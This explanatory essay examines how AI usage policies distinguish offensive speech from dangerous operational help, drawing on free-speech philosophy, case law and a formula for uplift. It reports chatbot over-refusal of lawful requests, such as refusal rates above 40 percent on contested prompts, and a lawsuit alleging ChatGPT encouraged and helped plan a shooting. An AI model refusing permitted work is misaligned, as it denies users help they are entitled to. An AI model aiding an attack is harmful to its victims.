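# Offensive Speech and Dangerous Help: How AI Usage Policies Tell Them Apart

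## The distinction and why AI companies need it

A usage policy is a company's published rules on what people may do with its AI models, which the company enforces through warnings, limits and bans. Most of these policies restrict both outputs that offend people and outputs that make someone more able to cause harm, though the two have little in common.

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for an essay arguing that people of a certain religion make bad citizens, and another asks for a working protocol for a nerve agent. Chatbots have often refused both, and developers have often labeled both refusals "safety". *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a survey of developers' rules, gives the example of Meta, whose short list of risks to train out of its Llama 2 model included terrorism, discrimination and unqualified medical advice. Chinese regulators use the term "safety"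 even more broadly. Their February 2024 guidance on "basic safety requirements" names 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including subverting state power.

A bigoted essay can hurt the people it describes and persuade some of its readers. It leads to worse harm only if those readers act, and other people can argue against it in the meantime. A nerve agent harms the body directly, so argument can't prevent the injury. One competent user with a good protocol for making one might kill hundreds, whereas a new bigoted essay adds to the many that already exist.

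Companies had a reason to lump offensive speech and dangerous help together anyway, since both make trouble for the company. OpenAI publishes a behaviour specification called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should respond. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft, which had "Reflect well on OpenAI" as one of its three objectives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A screenshot of a racist essay does reputational harm, and it is fair for a company to worry about that. But a chemical attack is a different worry, and when a company uses one word for both, outsiders can't tell which worry led to a given refusal.

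### Expressive content and operational uplift

Expressive content, such as an opinion, an insult or a short story, is output that affects the world by changing what its readers think or feel. Operational uplift is how much the model's help increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful act, compared with the best alternative available.

The baseline in that second definition is what the person could achieve without this model, using search engines, books, experts or other models. If a chatbot repeats a paragraph that any encyclopedia carries, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the subject. If it corrects the one mistake that has held up somebody's synthesis for a month, the uplift may be large, even if the correction is a single line that most readers would find dull. Uplift usually depends on actionable detail, such as quantities, steps, working code or corrections specific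 enough to follow. A history of a state's chemical weapons programme and a synthesis protocol share a topic, but only the protocol has this kind of detail. Developers care most about uplift towards CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) because the possible death toll is so high.

An output can fit both of these terms, because the first describes how an output affects the world and the second describes how much help it gives. OpenAI's 2024 announcement includes an example, though it was used there for another purpose. A security firm may want a model to write phishing emails so that it can train software to catch them, and a scammer may want the same emails. A phishing email works entirely through what its recipient comes to believe, and it also equips the sender to steal. It is also dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

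Other harmful outputs are neither offensive speech nor dangerous help. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI counts a wrong medication dosage as an "execution error". Such an error offends nobody and helps no wrongdoer, but it may put a patient in hospital. The distinction therefore applies to two large groups of refusals and can't sort every harm an AI system does.

### Four places to enforce a line

A company can treat the essay and the protocol differently at four points, and it can draw the line in a different place at each.

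The first tool is the usage policy, which applies to people and legally binds them because developers include it in their terms of service or in the licence that comes with a model. For some developers, it is the main tool. Of the 30 developers Klyman studied, 12 openly released the weights of their main models, which are the numbers that make a model work. Once a user downloads the weights and runs the model on a private machine, the developer can't monitor the user's conversations or close their account.

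The second point is training, where developers filter the data a model learns from and then fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests. For GPT-4, OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic material in the training data and fine-tuned the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. The behaviour specification guides this work and can rank some rules above others. In the 2025 Model Spec, "root" rules are meant to hold whatever a user or app developer writes. Context can override "guideline" rules, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing.

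Klyman also points out that developers usually train their models to stricter standards than they set for users. Many train their models to be polite without banning users from producing rude text. A model's refusal is therefore poor evidence that the company's policy forbids the request.

The third point is the classifier, a model that labels a request, an answer or a whole exchange as allowed or not, often in real time. A classifier might, for example, check each reply as the main model writes it and cut the reply off if it turns into synthesis instructions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats this layer as separate from its rules, so a real-time block does not by itself mean that the user has broken them. People who do legitimate work in certain risky fields, such as the life sciences and computer security, can apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

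The last method is account enforcement, which is based on what a person does over time. OpenAI's first Model Spec draft shows why a company would want it. Under that draft, the model refuses to give tips on getting away with shoplifting but tells a shop owner which methods to look out for, though a thief could use that answer too. OpenAI called this "the nature of knowledge at times" and relied on its usage policies and action against accounts to deal with such misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a cluster of accounts promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel, which had an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. A single post from such a campaign can look like anybody's opinion, but the pattern across accounts exposes it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company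 disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its policies between February 2024 and October 2025.

All four layers make mistakes, and a few terms for those mistakes come up often. Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 exchanges for attempts to get help making a chemical weapon, and 20 of them are real attempts. The classifier flags 50 exchanges, including 18 of the real attempts.

- Recall is the share of truly harmful exchanges that the classifier catches: here 18 of 20, or 90%.
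- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are truly harmful: here 18 of 50, or 36%.
- A false positive is a harmless exchange that the classifier flags. There are 32 here, and one might be a medical student asking how an antidote works.
- Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a request that its own policy allows, such as declining to summarise segregationist speeches for a history lesson.

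Anthropic was already testing its Claude 3 models for over-refusal in 2024, looking for cases where the model "unhelpfully refuses to answer a harmless prompt" (quoted in Klyman).

A developer can usually raise recall by flagging more, but this lowers precision. For nerve agents, that trade is easy to justify. Catching 18 attempts is worth annoying 32 students, and the developer might well accept annoying a hundred more to catch the last two. The trade is harder to justify for opinions, because a false positive blocks somebody's lawful speech, while a miss means that one more nasty essay exists. A company that applies a single "harmful content" threshold to both will probably set it wrongly for at least one of them.

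### How companies came to separate the two

Rules that ban offensive and dangerous things together are older than chatbots. Klyman notes that public libraries with 3D printers have forbidden patrons to print ghost guns (untraceable home-made firearms), sex toys and swastikas. OpenAI's early rules also grouped the two. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build tweet generators. For a while OpenAI had separate policies for content and use cases, which it merged in February 2023. A mirror copy of an early list of banned uses, dao-ai's *Usage policies*, puts "hateful, harassing, or violent content" straight after illegal activity and child sexual abuse material.

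Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 policies in his survey, which he last updated in April 2024. Harassment or abuse was explicitly banned in 26 policies, discrimination in 21, and weapons in only seven. Klyman counted a ban only where the wording was nearly identical to his category, so the other 23 policies may still have covered weapons under a broader term such as "illegal activity". The counts do show that developers named abusive speech far more often than weapons.

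The best-documented objection from free-speech advocates is *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024), a report for the think tank The Future of Free Speech. It compared the policies of six chatbots, as of January 2024, with Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires restrictions on speech to be clear, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. None of the six hate-speech rules met this standard. For example, none defined precisely which groups it protected, and Anthropic's list of protected traits ended with the open-ended phrase "any other identifying trait". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also gave the chatbots 28 prompts on contested subjects and were refused more than 40 percent of the time, though they called this evidence anecdotal.

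They also argued that restrictions on hate speech, where a society needs them, should fall mostly on the systems that publish. A social media post reaches people who never asked for it, while a chatbot's answer goes only to the person who did. This is a good argument about private reading, but a weaker one about the prompts that chatbots refused, because most of those were requests for Facebook posts, which people write in order to publish.

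Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama wrote that nobody wants chatbots helping users to create "biohazards, weapons, or malware", and that developers must prevent them from producing bomb-making manuals. But they objected to companies treating lawful but unpleasant opinion as though it belonged in the same category. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, relayed their findings and added the suspicion that a model that openly refuses to produce some outputs may also be subtly slanting the ones it does produce.

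OpenAI's first Model Spec draft, three months later, had already begun to separate dangerous help from offensive speech. "Don't provide information hazards" was a rule, while "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate" was only a default behaviour, which ranked lower. But the rules also banned "not safe for work" content, so the separation was incomplete.

On February 12, 2025, OpenAI stated the distinction clearly in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The company wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", provided the model is not causing significant harm, and that the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb. OpenAI credited outside feedback in general but named no critics, so it is unclear how much the free-speech campaign influenced the statement. The company also kept some limits on expression. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz,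 lists the new version's headings, which include both "No topic is off limits" and "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups".

That settlement has lasted. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026, and in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The big companies' usage policies have not all changed to match it. OpenAI's current policy names "hate-based violence" but has no general clause on hate speech, while Anthropic's has hateful behaviour under the heading next to weapons.

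It is still an open question whether a company can coherently be permissive about offensive expression and strict about dangerous help, and whether anyone can apply such a rule to real requests without too many mistakes. The essay and the nerve agent are easy to tell apart, but cases where the words or pictures themselves do the harm are more difficult. A campaign of abusive messages against a woman consists entirely of expression, yet the senders are using it to drive her out of her job. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person, including AI-generated ones, made or shared without that person's consent. It harms its subject even when every viewer knows the picture is fake. Political and personal persuasion is also difficult, because the case for leniency towards expression relies on the idea that readers make up their own minds. That idea would be harder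 to defend if a model could change minds far more reliably than a human writer.

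## Being persuaded and being equipped: the case for treating them differently

"A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is the best-known defence of the idea that readers make up their own minds. Governments stop most acts that do serious harm, and Scanlon asked why they should tolerate speech that does just as much. His answer depends on how the speech causes harm, so it protects a bigoted essay but lets a government ban a recipe for nerve gas, his own example. Scanlon later abandoned much of the argument, though American courts drew a similar line without it.

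### Scanlon's principle and the nerve-gas recipe

Scanlon started from an account of legitimate government. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, a set of notes for a philosophy of law course, breaks the argument into steps that come to this:

1. A government is legitimate only if its citizens can accept its authority while still seeing themselves as equal, autonomous and rational.
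2. People who see themselves this way must regard themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action.
3. They would give up that sovereignty if they let the government suppress speech because it might convince them of something false, or convince them that a harmful act was a good idea.

So a legitimate government can't suppress speech for those reasons. Scanlon called this conclusion the Millian principle, after John Stuart Mill. Under this principle, two kinds of harm can't help justify any legal restriction on expression. One is the harm of coming to believe something false. The other is the harm that follows when people act on what they have heard or read, if the expression only led them to think the act "worth performing".

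Scanlon rules out a type of justification, so a government can lack the right to ban a text for one reason and still have the right to restrict it for another. Police may arrest a man who reads the bigoted essay and then attacks his neighbour. They may also stop someone from reading it aloud through a loudspeaker at three in the morning, because lost sleep has nothing to do with anyone's beliefs.

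Scanlon imagined a misanthrope who discovers how to make nerve gas in a kitchen from household ingredients. The law could obviously stop him from handing out free samples in aerosol cans, and Scanlon thought it could just as obviously stop him from handing out the recipe. Either act would make everyone less safe by making most people more able to hurt each other, and it didn't matter to Scanlon that one of them used words.

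So Scanlon distinguished speech that gives people reasons from speech that gives them "the means to do what they wanted to do anyway", rather than distinguishing speech from action.

The division rests on a view about responsibility. The man who attacked his neighbour had considered the essay's claims and judged them good enough to act on. He could have rejected them, as most readers would. In Scanlon's phrase, the essay's contribution is "superseded by the agent's own judgment".

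Someone who gasses a train with the inventor's recipe has also made a decision, and is just as guilty. But he was deciding whether to kill people, and the recipe had no bearing on that. An argument influences readers only as far as they accept it, whereas a recipe works equally well for a reader who despises its author. The killer's judgment therefore can't supersede the inventor's contribution, because he could follow the recipe without having to judge it.

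### Weak points in the argument

Information often gives a person both a reason to act and the means to do it. The MIT notes give the example of someone who tells a robber that a certain bank has lax security. This makes the robbery easier and makes it look more worthwhile. The combination to the safe does the same, so why wouldn't the Millian principle protect someone who reveals it?

One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the information would help a robber who has already made up his mind. The combination would help a great deal, news of lax security would help somewhat, and a pamphlet on the wickedness of bankers wouldn't help at all. This test is close to the question of operational uplift, and it turns Scanlon's sharp line into a matter of degree. That seems right in the bank case, but it means that anyone who applies the line has to estimate how much the information would help.

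The law professor Frederick Schauer raised the more basic objection that if respect for autonomy protects speech, it ought to protect a good deal of action too. A shop that sells a man a gun also leaves him to decide whether to shoot anyone, yet few people think his freedom to choose means the sale can't be regulated. In *On the Distinction Between Speech and Action*, Schauer (2015) concluded that autonomy alone can't explain why speech deserves more protection than action, and that the explanation would need far better evidence that the two differ in their consequences.

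Scanlon can partly answer this objection. He already treats the recipe like the aerosol can, so he can treat the gun the same way. The objection is a bigger problem for people who want to protect all speech, including instructions. But Scanlon still has to explain why giving reasons is special, and his account assumes that hearers actually weigh the reasons they get.

Sometimes they don't. Hurley, in *Bypassing Conscious Control*, pointed out that defenders of free speech usually treat influences that slip past a hearer's deliberation as negligible, and that research on imitation gives grounds for doubt. Scanlon allowed for extreme cases, such as a false shout of "fire" in a crowded theatre, where panic leaves nobody time to think. If milder versions are common, the hearer's judgment supersedes much less than he supposed. Children are another problem, since the argument is about rational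 adults and many chatbot users are teenagers. (How well the principle survives machines built to persuade is a matter for the section on persuasion.)

Scanlon himself came to think the principle protected too much. In *Freedom of expression and categories of expression* (1979), he conceded that it had implausible results. It was hard to reconcile with laws against deceptive advertising, which exist to stop people from forming false beliefs, or with the ban on cigarette commercials on American television. He proposed weighing several interests instead of applying a single principle: people's interest in being able to express themselves, audiences' interest in access to information and opinion, and everyone's interest in living in a society where the other two are met.

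In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) called himself "someone who once made a mistaken appeal to autonomy" and asked whether everybody could please stop talking about it. Yet he kept the principle for public discourse, meaning discussion of how people should govern themselves. He argued that governments must not censor political speech for fear that citizens will believe falsehoods, because citizens have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics and a censor's power clearly threatens it. Laws against false advertising may be fine because they threaten no such interest and may even serve it.

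Scanlon's later view still separates the essay from the recipe, though less absolutely, because it doesn't guarantee that expression will always be protected. An essay on who makes a good citizen is political speech, however ugly, and a government that could ban it could ban a great deal else. Hardly anyone needs a working nerve-agent protocol to form an opinion, and suppressing such a protocol gives a government little control over what people think.

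Godfrey-Smith's *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (2026) tries to save more of Scanlon's original theory. It keeps the idea that making up one's mind has a special status, but drops the theory of the state behind it and extends the idea to institutional rules and social norms. The extension matters here because an AI company's usage policy is an institutional rule. Godfrey-Smith found it "notable" that Scanlon needed some extra argument to exclude the nerve-gas recipe, and admitted that without the theory of the state, the value of open discussion may have to go "into the mix" with other benefits and harms.

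### Speech that does harm in being said

Other critics accept that people are responsible for what they do after reading something, but argue that harm can occur before they act.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known version of this case in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He asks readers to imagine a Muslim father walking with his children and seeing a sign that tells people not to serve Muslims or speak to them. Waldron worries that a passer-by might obey the sign, but he is also concerned with what he calls "assurance", the confidence people in a decent society have that others will treat them as members in good standing. A town full of such signs destroys that assurance for the people they target, even if nobody has yet refused to serve them. Waldron distinguished this loss of standing from hurt feelings, which he didn't think the law should prevent.

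Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, had the strongest reply. He argued that a majority may fairly impose anti-discrimination laws on a bigot only if the bigot had the chance to speak against them. Silencing him makes it less fair to enforce those laws against him. Waldron answered that a society can settle some questions, such as whether a race is human, and doesn't need to keep debating them. Both points have some merit, but neither helps much in deciding what a chatbot should write, because Waldron was mainly writing about things that stay visible in public, such as posters, leaflets and websites. An essay read in a private chat doesn't take away anyone's assurance unless the user publishes it.

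The speech-act argument goes further than Waldron's. It comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that people often do things *in* saying something, as well as causing effects *by* saying it. A manager who says "you're fired" may upset the employee, which is an effect of the words. But saying the words is also how the manager ends the job. Austin called acts of this kind illocutions.

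In 1993 the philosopher Rae Langton applied this to speech that ranks people. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa enacted the words "Blacks are not permitted to vote", the words took away a right. Langton argued that pornography might subordinate women in a similar way, and might also silence them by creating conditions in which a woman's "no" fails to count as a refusal. Langton (2026) returns to what people can do with words in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between rules that impose duties, such as the law against theft, and rules that confer powers, such as those that let people make contracts and wills. On this view, people can lose freedom of speech without any censor if others stop recognising what they are trying to do by speaking.

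Critics asked where a pornographer gets the legislator's authority. Mary Kate McGowan answered that speakers often don't need such authority, a view she developed in *Just Words* (2019). Every conversation has norms about what is acceptable, and each remark can shift them. When a man on a factory floor makes a degrading joke about a female colleague and nobody objects, he makes the next such joke more acceptable there, whatever the others privately believe.

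The silencing claim is the most vulnerable part. Godfrey-Smith agrees with critics that it requires listeners to fail to understand what a woman is saying, not merely to think little of her, and this is a demanding condition. McGowan's claim is easier to believe, but it concerns the norms of a particular group, and a private exchange with a chatbot involves only one person. That changes if the model posts in a company's group chat. It may also change if a model consulted by hundreds of millions of people tells them, in its own voice, that some group is inferior, because a model so widely consulted has something like the standing that Langton's critics thought the pornographer lacked.

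These arguments weaken the permissive half of a policy because they show that a company can't defend every offensive output by appealing to the reader's judgment. Some expressive content does harm before any reader has judged it. Threats are the clearest example, and harassment and fake intimate images may be others. The arguments don't affect the strict half, because the case against handing out the inventor's recipe doesn't depend on a theory of speech acts.

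### How American courts drew a similar line

The US First Amendment bars the government from restricting freedom of speech, but courts have always recognised exceptions. The exception for incitement has roots in an example from Mill. He wrote that a newspaper may say corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker may deserve punishment for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) gave the idea its modern form. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence, and the trial court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless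 action and is likely to succeed. The imminence requirement serves the same purpose as the hearer's judgment does for Scanlon. The law holds the person who acts responsible, and can also punish the speaker only when there is no time to think and answer back.

Courts have treated technical information differently, but much less consistently. In 1979, the left-wing magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it in *United States v. Progressive*, saying he saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details for an informed debate. His reasoning is very close to Scanlon's later view.

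The case also shows why it matters what information is already available. Morland had worked from interviews and unclassified material, and the judge conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. Six months later a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much the same information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was lawful.

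*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Press. In 1993 James Perry followed much of its advice when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The families sued the publisher. The trial judge dismissed the case under *Brandenburg* because a book sold by mail order does not incite imminent crime. The federal appeals court reversed, reasoning that *Brandenburg* did not protect the manual because it was closer to aiding and abetting a crime than to advocating one. Paladin's insurer settled before trial.

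Reading *Rice* as a general rule about instructions would be a mistake, because Paladin had formally agreed, to get a quick ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. No careful publisher will make that concession again. Kendrick (2016), in *Free Speech and Guilty Minds*, explains why intent mattered so much. If liability depended only on risk, a speaker's state of mind would be irrelevant, yet most people recoil from punishing speakers for harm they neither intended nor foresaw. The lawsuit also didn't make the book hard to get. A Google search turned up about eight copies online, according to *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech*, the Berkman Center's notes from a talk at Harvard.

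The speaker at that talk was Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has thought extensively about whether a general rule for instructions is possible. According to a summary by Stanford CIS (2004), he defines crime-facilitating speech as any communication that conveys information making it easier or safer for some of its audience to commit crimes, torts, acts of war or suicide, or to get away with them, whether or not the speaker intends it. The Supreme Court has never squarely ruled on the category.

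The breadth of that definition is the difficulty. Volokh (2004), in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, which the Stanford Law Review published the following year, brings under it the publication of abortion providers' names, discussions of gaps in security systems and even websites that sell term papers. Chemistry textbooks and detective novels would qualify as well. A rule against everything in the category would therefore be absurd, and the obvious ways to narrow it have drawbacks:

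- A rule based on the speaker's purpose would catch few people, since speakers rarely reveal one, and it would tempt juries to infer bad motives from unpopular politics.
- A rule based on knowledge would catch nearly everybody, because the publisher of any chemistry textbook knows that somewhere a reader will misuse it.
- A rule based on usefulness to criminals would catch the security researcher who reports a flaw so that a company will fix it.

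Volokh concluded that the law should be able to restrict speech in a few narrow cases, such as when a speaker gives information to particular people knowing that they are likely to commit a crime with it, when the speech has almost no lawful use, and when it could help cause extraordinarily grave harm, as details of nuclear or biological weapons could.

Congress has written one narrow rule, a statute that makes it a crime to teach a person to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction "knowing that such person intends" to use the lesson for a federal crime of violence. Volokh reproduces it in *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech*. Such a rule fits a chatbot awkwardly because a chatbot answers one person at a time, like a tutor rather than a publisher, but seldom has information about who that person is.

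### The human-rights standard

Most of the world works with a different text, Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart "information and ideas of all kinds". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama used this treaty to grade chatbot policies. The aims that can justify a restriction include national security, public order and the rights of others, so a ban on publishing nerve-agent protocols would easily be allowed.

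Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. This departs sharply from American law, since *Brandenburg* allows a state to punish only incitement to imminent lawbreaking. Article 20 doesn't require imminence, and it covers incitement to hostility, which isn't itself a crime. The United States ratified the treaty in 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 would not oblige it to restrict protected speech.

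A loose reading of Article 20 would let a government ban most bigoted essays. In 2012 a group of experts convened by the UN human rights office tried to prevent that with the Rabat Plan of Action, which gives six factors for deciding when speech is serious enough to be a crime: the context, the speaker's standing, the intent (recklessness is not enough), the content and form, the speech's reach, and the likelihood and imminence of harm.

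A party leader who read the bigoted essay on national television in the week after a riot, and called on viewers to drive out their neighbours, would probably meet all six Rabat criteria. A student who asks a chatbot for the same essay and reads it alone meets perhaps one, the content. Rabat is therefore almost as lenient as American law about private reading, but much stricter about publication by people with influence. This gives a company that operates worldwide a strong reason to consider where an output is going as well as what it contains.

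The human-rights standard also makes it easier to say whose freedom is at stake when an AI writes something, because it protects people without requiring the model to have rights of its own. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, argues that people have a right to seek and receive information of any kind, including AI outputs, and that users have a right to share an output as part of their own speech.

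### When the speaker is a model

American lawyers have found that question harder. "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" (2023), by Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, argues that the First Amendment probably covers what a model writes, chiefly because users have a right to read it and to use it in their own speech. The protection would be no greater than a human writer gets. Volokh's *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) adds that established exceptions, such as defamation, would still apply.

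Salib (2024) took the opposite side in *AI outputs are not protected speech*. He argued that when a chatbot writes a paragraph, nobody with constitutional rights is communicating anything. The model has no rights, and its developers neither wrote the paragraph nor knew what it would contain. He was worried about AI safety laws. If every output counts as protected speech, a law that makes developers stop their models from explaining how to build a weapon has to survive the kind of review courts apply to censorship, and many such laws wouldn't.

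Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, has the opposite fear, that if outputs are mere conduct, the government may decide what chatbots are allowed to tell people.

Both fears are reasonable, but they concern different outputs. Salib's best examples are of dangerous help, while Barthold's argument is most convincing for opinions. A court that asked only whether "AI output" is speech would have to give one answer for both. Scanlon's distinction avoids this because his argument is about the hearer. A citizen who wants to hear the case against a war loses just as much when a government censors a chatbot as when it censors a newspaper. If the law may stop a human inventor from handing out the nerve-gas recipe, it may certainly stop a machine from doing the same.

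Scanlon's definition of an act of expression may not cover what a model writes. It requires that somebody *intends* to convey a proposition or an attitude, and it's doubtful that a model intends anything. A similar point came up in the first important court case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a role-play chatbot after her teenage son killed himself. National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes her argument that output is not speech unless a human means to say something by it. Her lawyers cited an older case in which an appeals court refused to consider whether Blackie, a talking cat, had a right to free speech, because he was not a person.

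On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida refused to dismiss most of the mother's claims, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, emphasizes that last qualifier and notes that the judge let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The ruling was therefore much narrower than some headlines suggested.

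The free-speech group FIRE asked for an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). It objected that the judge had relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had wondered whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful is still making an expressive choice of its own. The parties settled, so no appeals court answered the question. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) reported in July that courts had still given no definitive guidance.

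A newer lawsuit involves both persuading and equipping. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*) and helped the gunman plan it (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone.

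If the court treats the output as speech, different precedents apply to the two allegations. The encouragement claim would have to meet the *Brandenburg* test, which is very hard. The claim about help with planning looks more like *Rice*, but OpenAI has made no concession like Paladin's, so the widow has to show that the company's state of mind was culpable enough.

Courts can sometimes avoid deciding whether a model speaks. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to win dismissal of a suit over false statements by its AI. A court can hear such a claim without settling that question because human speakers are liable for defamation too.

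### Why a company may be stricter than the law

None of these cases requires a company to answer anyone. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a private developer may refuse to discuss hydrogen bombs or any other subject. Schauer mentions corporations and private universities among the places where people have to work out from scratch how much speech to allow, without a constitution to settle the question.

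AI companies have good reasons to refuse some dangerous help that the law allows. The law is lenient partly because its penalties are severe. A vague statute on instructions could put a chemistry teacher in prison, while a vague refusal rule would only make the teacher look in a textbook. Courts also usually act after the harm is done, as in *Rice*, while a company can refuse before anyone is hurt. And a company doesn't have to prove what a user intended, the problem on which most of the general rules Volokh considered failed. It can withhold a nerve-agent protocol from everyone, even though some of the people it refuses will be honest chemists.

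These advantages don't carry over well to opinions. A company is no better able than a government to judge which political views are too wrong for adults to read, and being able to refuse quickly only makes it easier to refuse too much. The usual reply is that a company's users, unlike people subject to a state, can go to a competitor. That reply is weaker when a handful of companies supply most of the market and train their models to similar standards. Aswad holds that companies offering general-purpose models should respect freedom of expression in their operations. No court will enforce that against them, but it fits Godfrey-Smith's view that institutions as well as governments can wrongly interfere with people making up their minds.

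Besides protecting its reputation, a company has one good reason to be stricter than American law about some offensive material. It sells to people in countries that have passed laws to implement Article 20.

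## Measuring how much a model adds to the ability to do harm

Suppose a person sets out to do something harmful. Let p1 be their chance of succeeding with a model's help, and p0 their baseline chance using the best alternative to the model. Operational uplift is p1 − p0.

Researchers often report the ratio p1/p0 instead. A ratio makes it easier to compare tasks of different difficulty, but it can mislead badly when p0 is tiny. A model that raises a person's chance of building a weapon from one in a million to one in 100,000 multiplies it by ten, but that person will still almost certainly fail. A model that raises a burglar's chance of success from 40% to 80% only doubles it, but 40 more of every 100 attempted burglaries succeed. A small p0 also makes the measured ratio unstable. If three people in a trial succeed with a model and one person in an equally large control group succeeds without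 it, the ratio is three. One more success in the control group would cut the ratio to 1.5, although the difference, p1 − p0, would hardly change.

To get from uplift to harm, multiply it by the number of people who try and by the damage each success does:

*Expected added harm = attempts × (p1 − p0) × harm per success*

Here are two invented cases.

| | Mass-casualty weapon | Scam |
|---|---|---|
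| Attempts | 10 | 1,000 |
| Success without the model (p0) | 1% | 40% |
| Success with the model (p1) | 3% | 50% |
| Uplift (p1 − p0) | 2 points | 10 points |
| Harm per success | 10,000 deaths | $1,000 |
| Expected added harm | 2,000 deaths | $100,000 |

The weapon is far worse, even though the scammers get five times as much uplift and there are a hundred times as many of them. Even if a life were valued at only $1 million, 2,000 deaths would amount to $2 billion, which is 20,000 times what the model added to the scammers' takings.

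The figure of 2,000 deaths is an average over very different outcomes. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% without the model and 26% with it. Most of the time nobody dies, with or without the model, so a few years without deaths would be poor evidence that a company had been too strict.

For a bigoted essay, the formula gives a very small result. Anyone who can write a paragraph can write one, and plenty are already online, so p0 is close to 1 and the model can hardly raise the chance of success. If 1,000 people want such an essay and the model raises their success rate from 99% to 99.9%, nine more of them get one.

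The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but a tool that makes a crime look feasible may tempt people who would never have tried. If the model also raises the number of weapon attempts from 10 to 15, expected deaths go from 1,000 without the model to 4,500 with it, an increase of 3,500 instead of 2,000. A persuasive essay could add attempts in the same way (the section on persuasion covers how well models persuade people). The formula also holds harm per success constant, but a model may let one scammer work on 50 victims at once. Finally, the formula doesn't account for honest chemists who are refused help, so it can estimate what a refusal prevents but can't settle whether the refusal is worth it.

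### Information hazards and marginal risk

OpenAI's first Model Spec draft told models not to provide "information hazards", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defined them as risks that come from spreading "true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the definition covers only true information, it leaves out most of what a bigoted essay contains, as well as a recipe that doesn't work.

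Bostrom distinguished several types of information hazard. A data hazard is a specific piece of data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which facts are important, even if those facts are already known.

Attention hazards complicate the common defence that a chatbot only repeated public information. A fact may sit in a library for decades without helping a would-be attacker who doesn't know it matters. So p0 has to reflect the chance that this person would have found the fact and recognised its use without the chatbot, which may be much lower than the chance that the fact is online.

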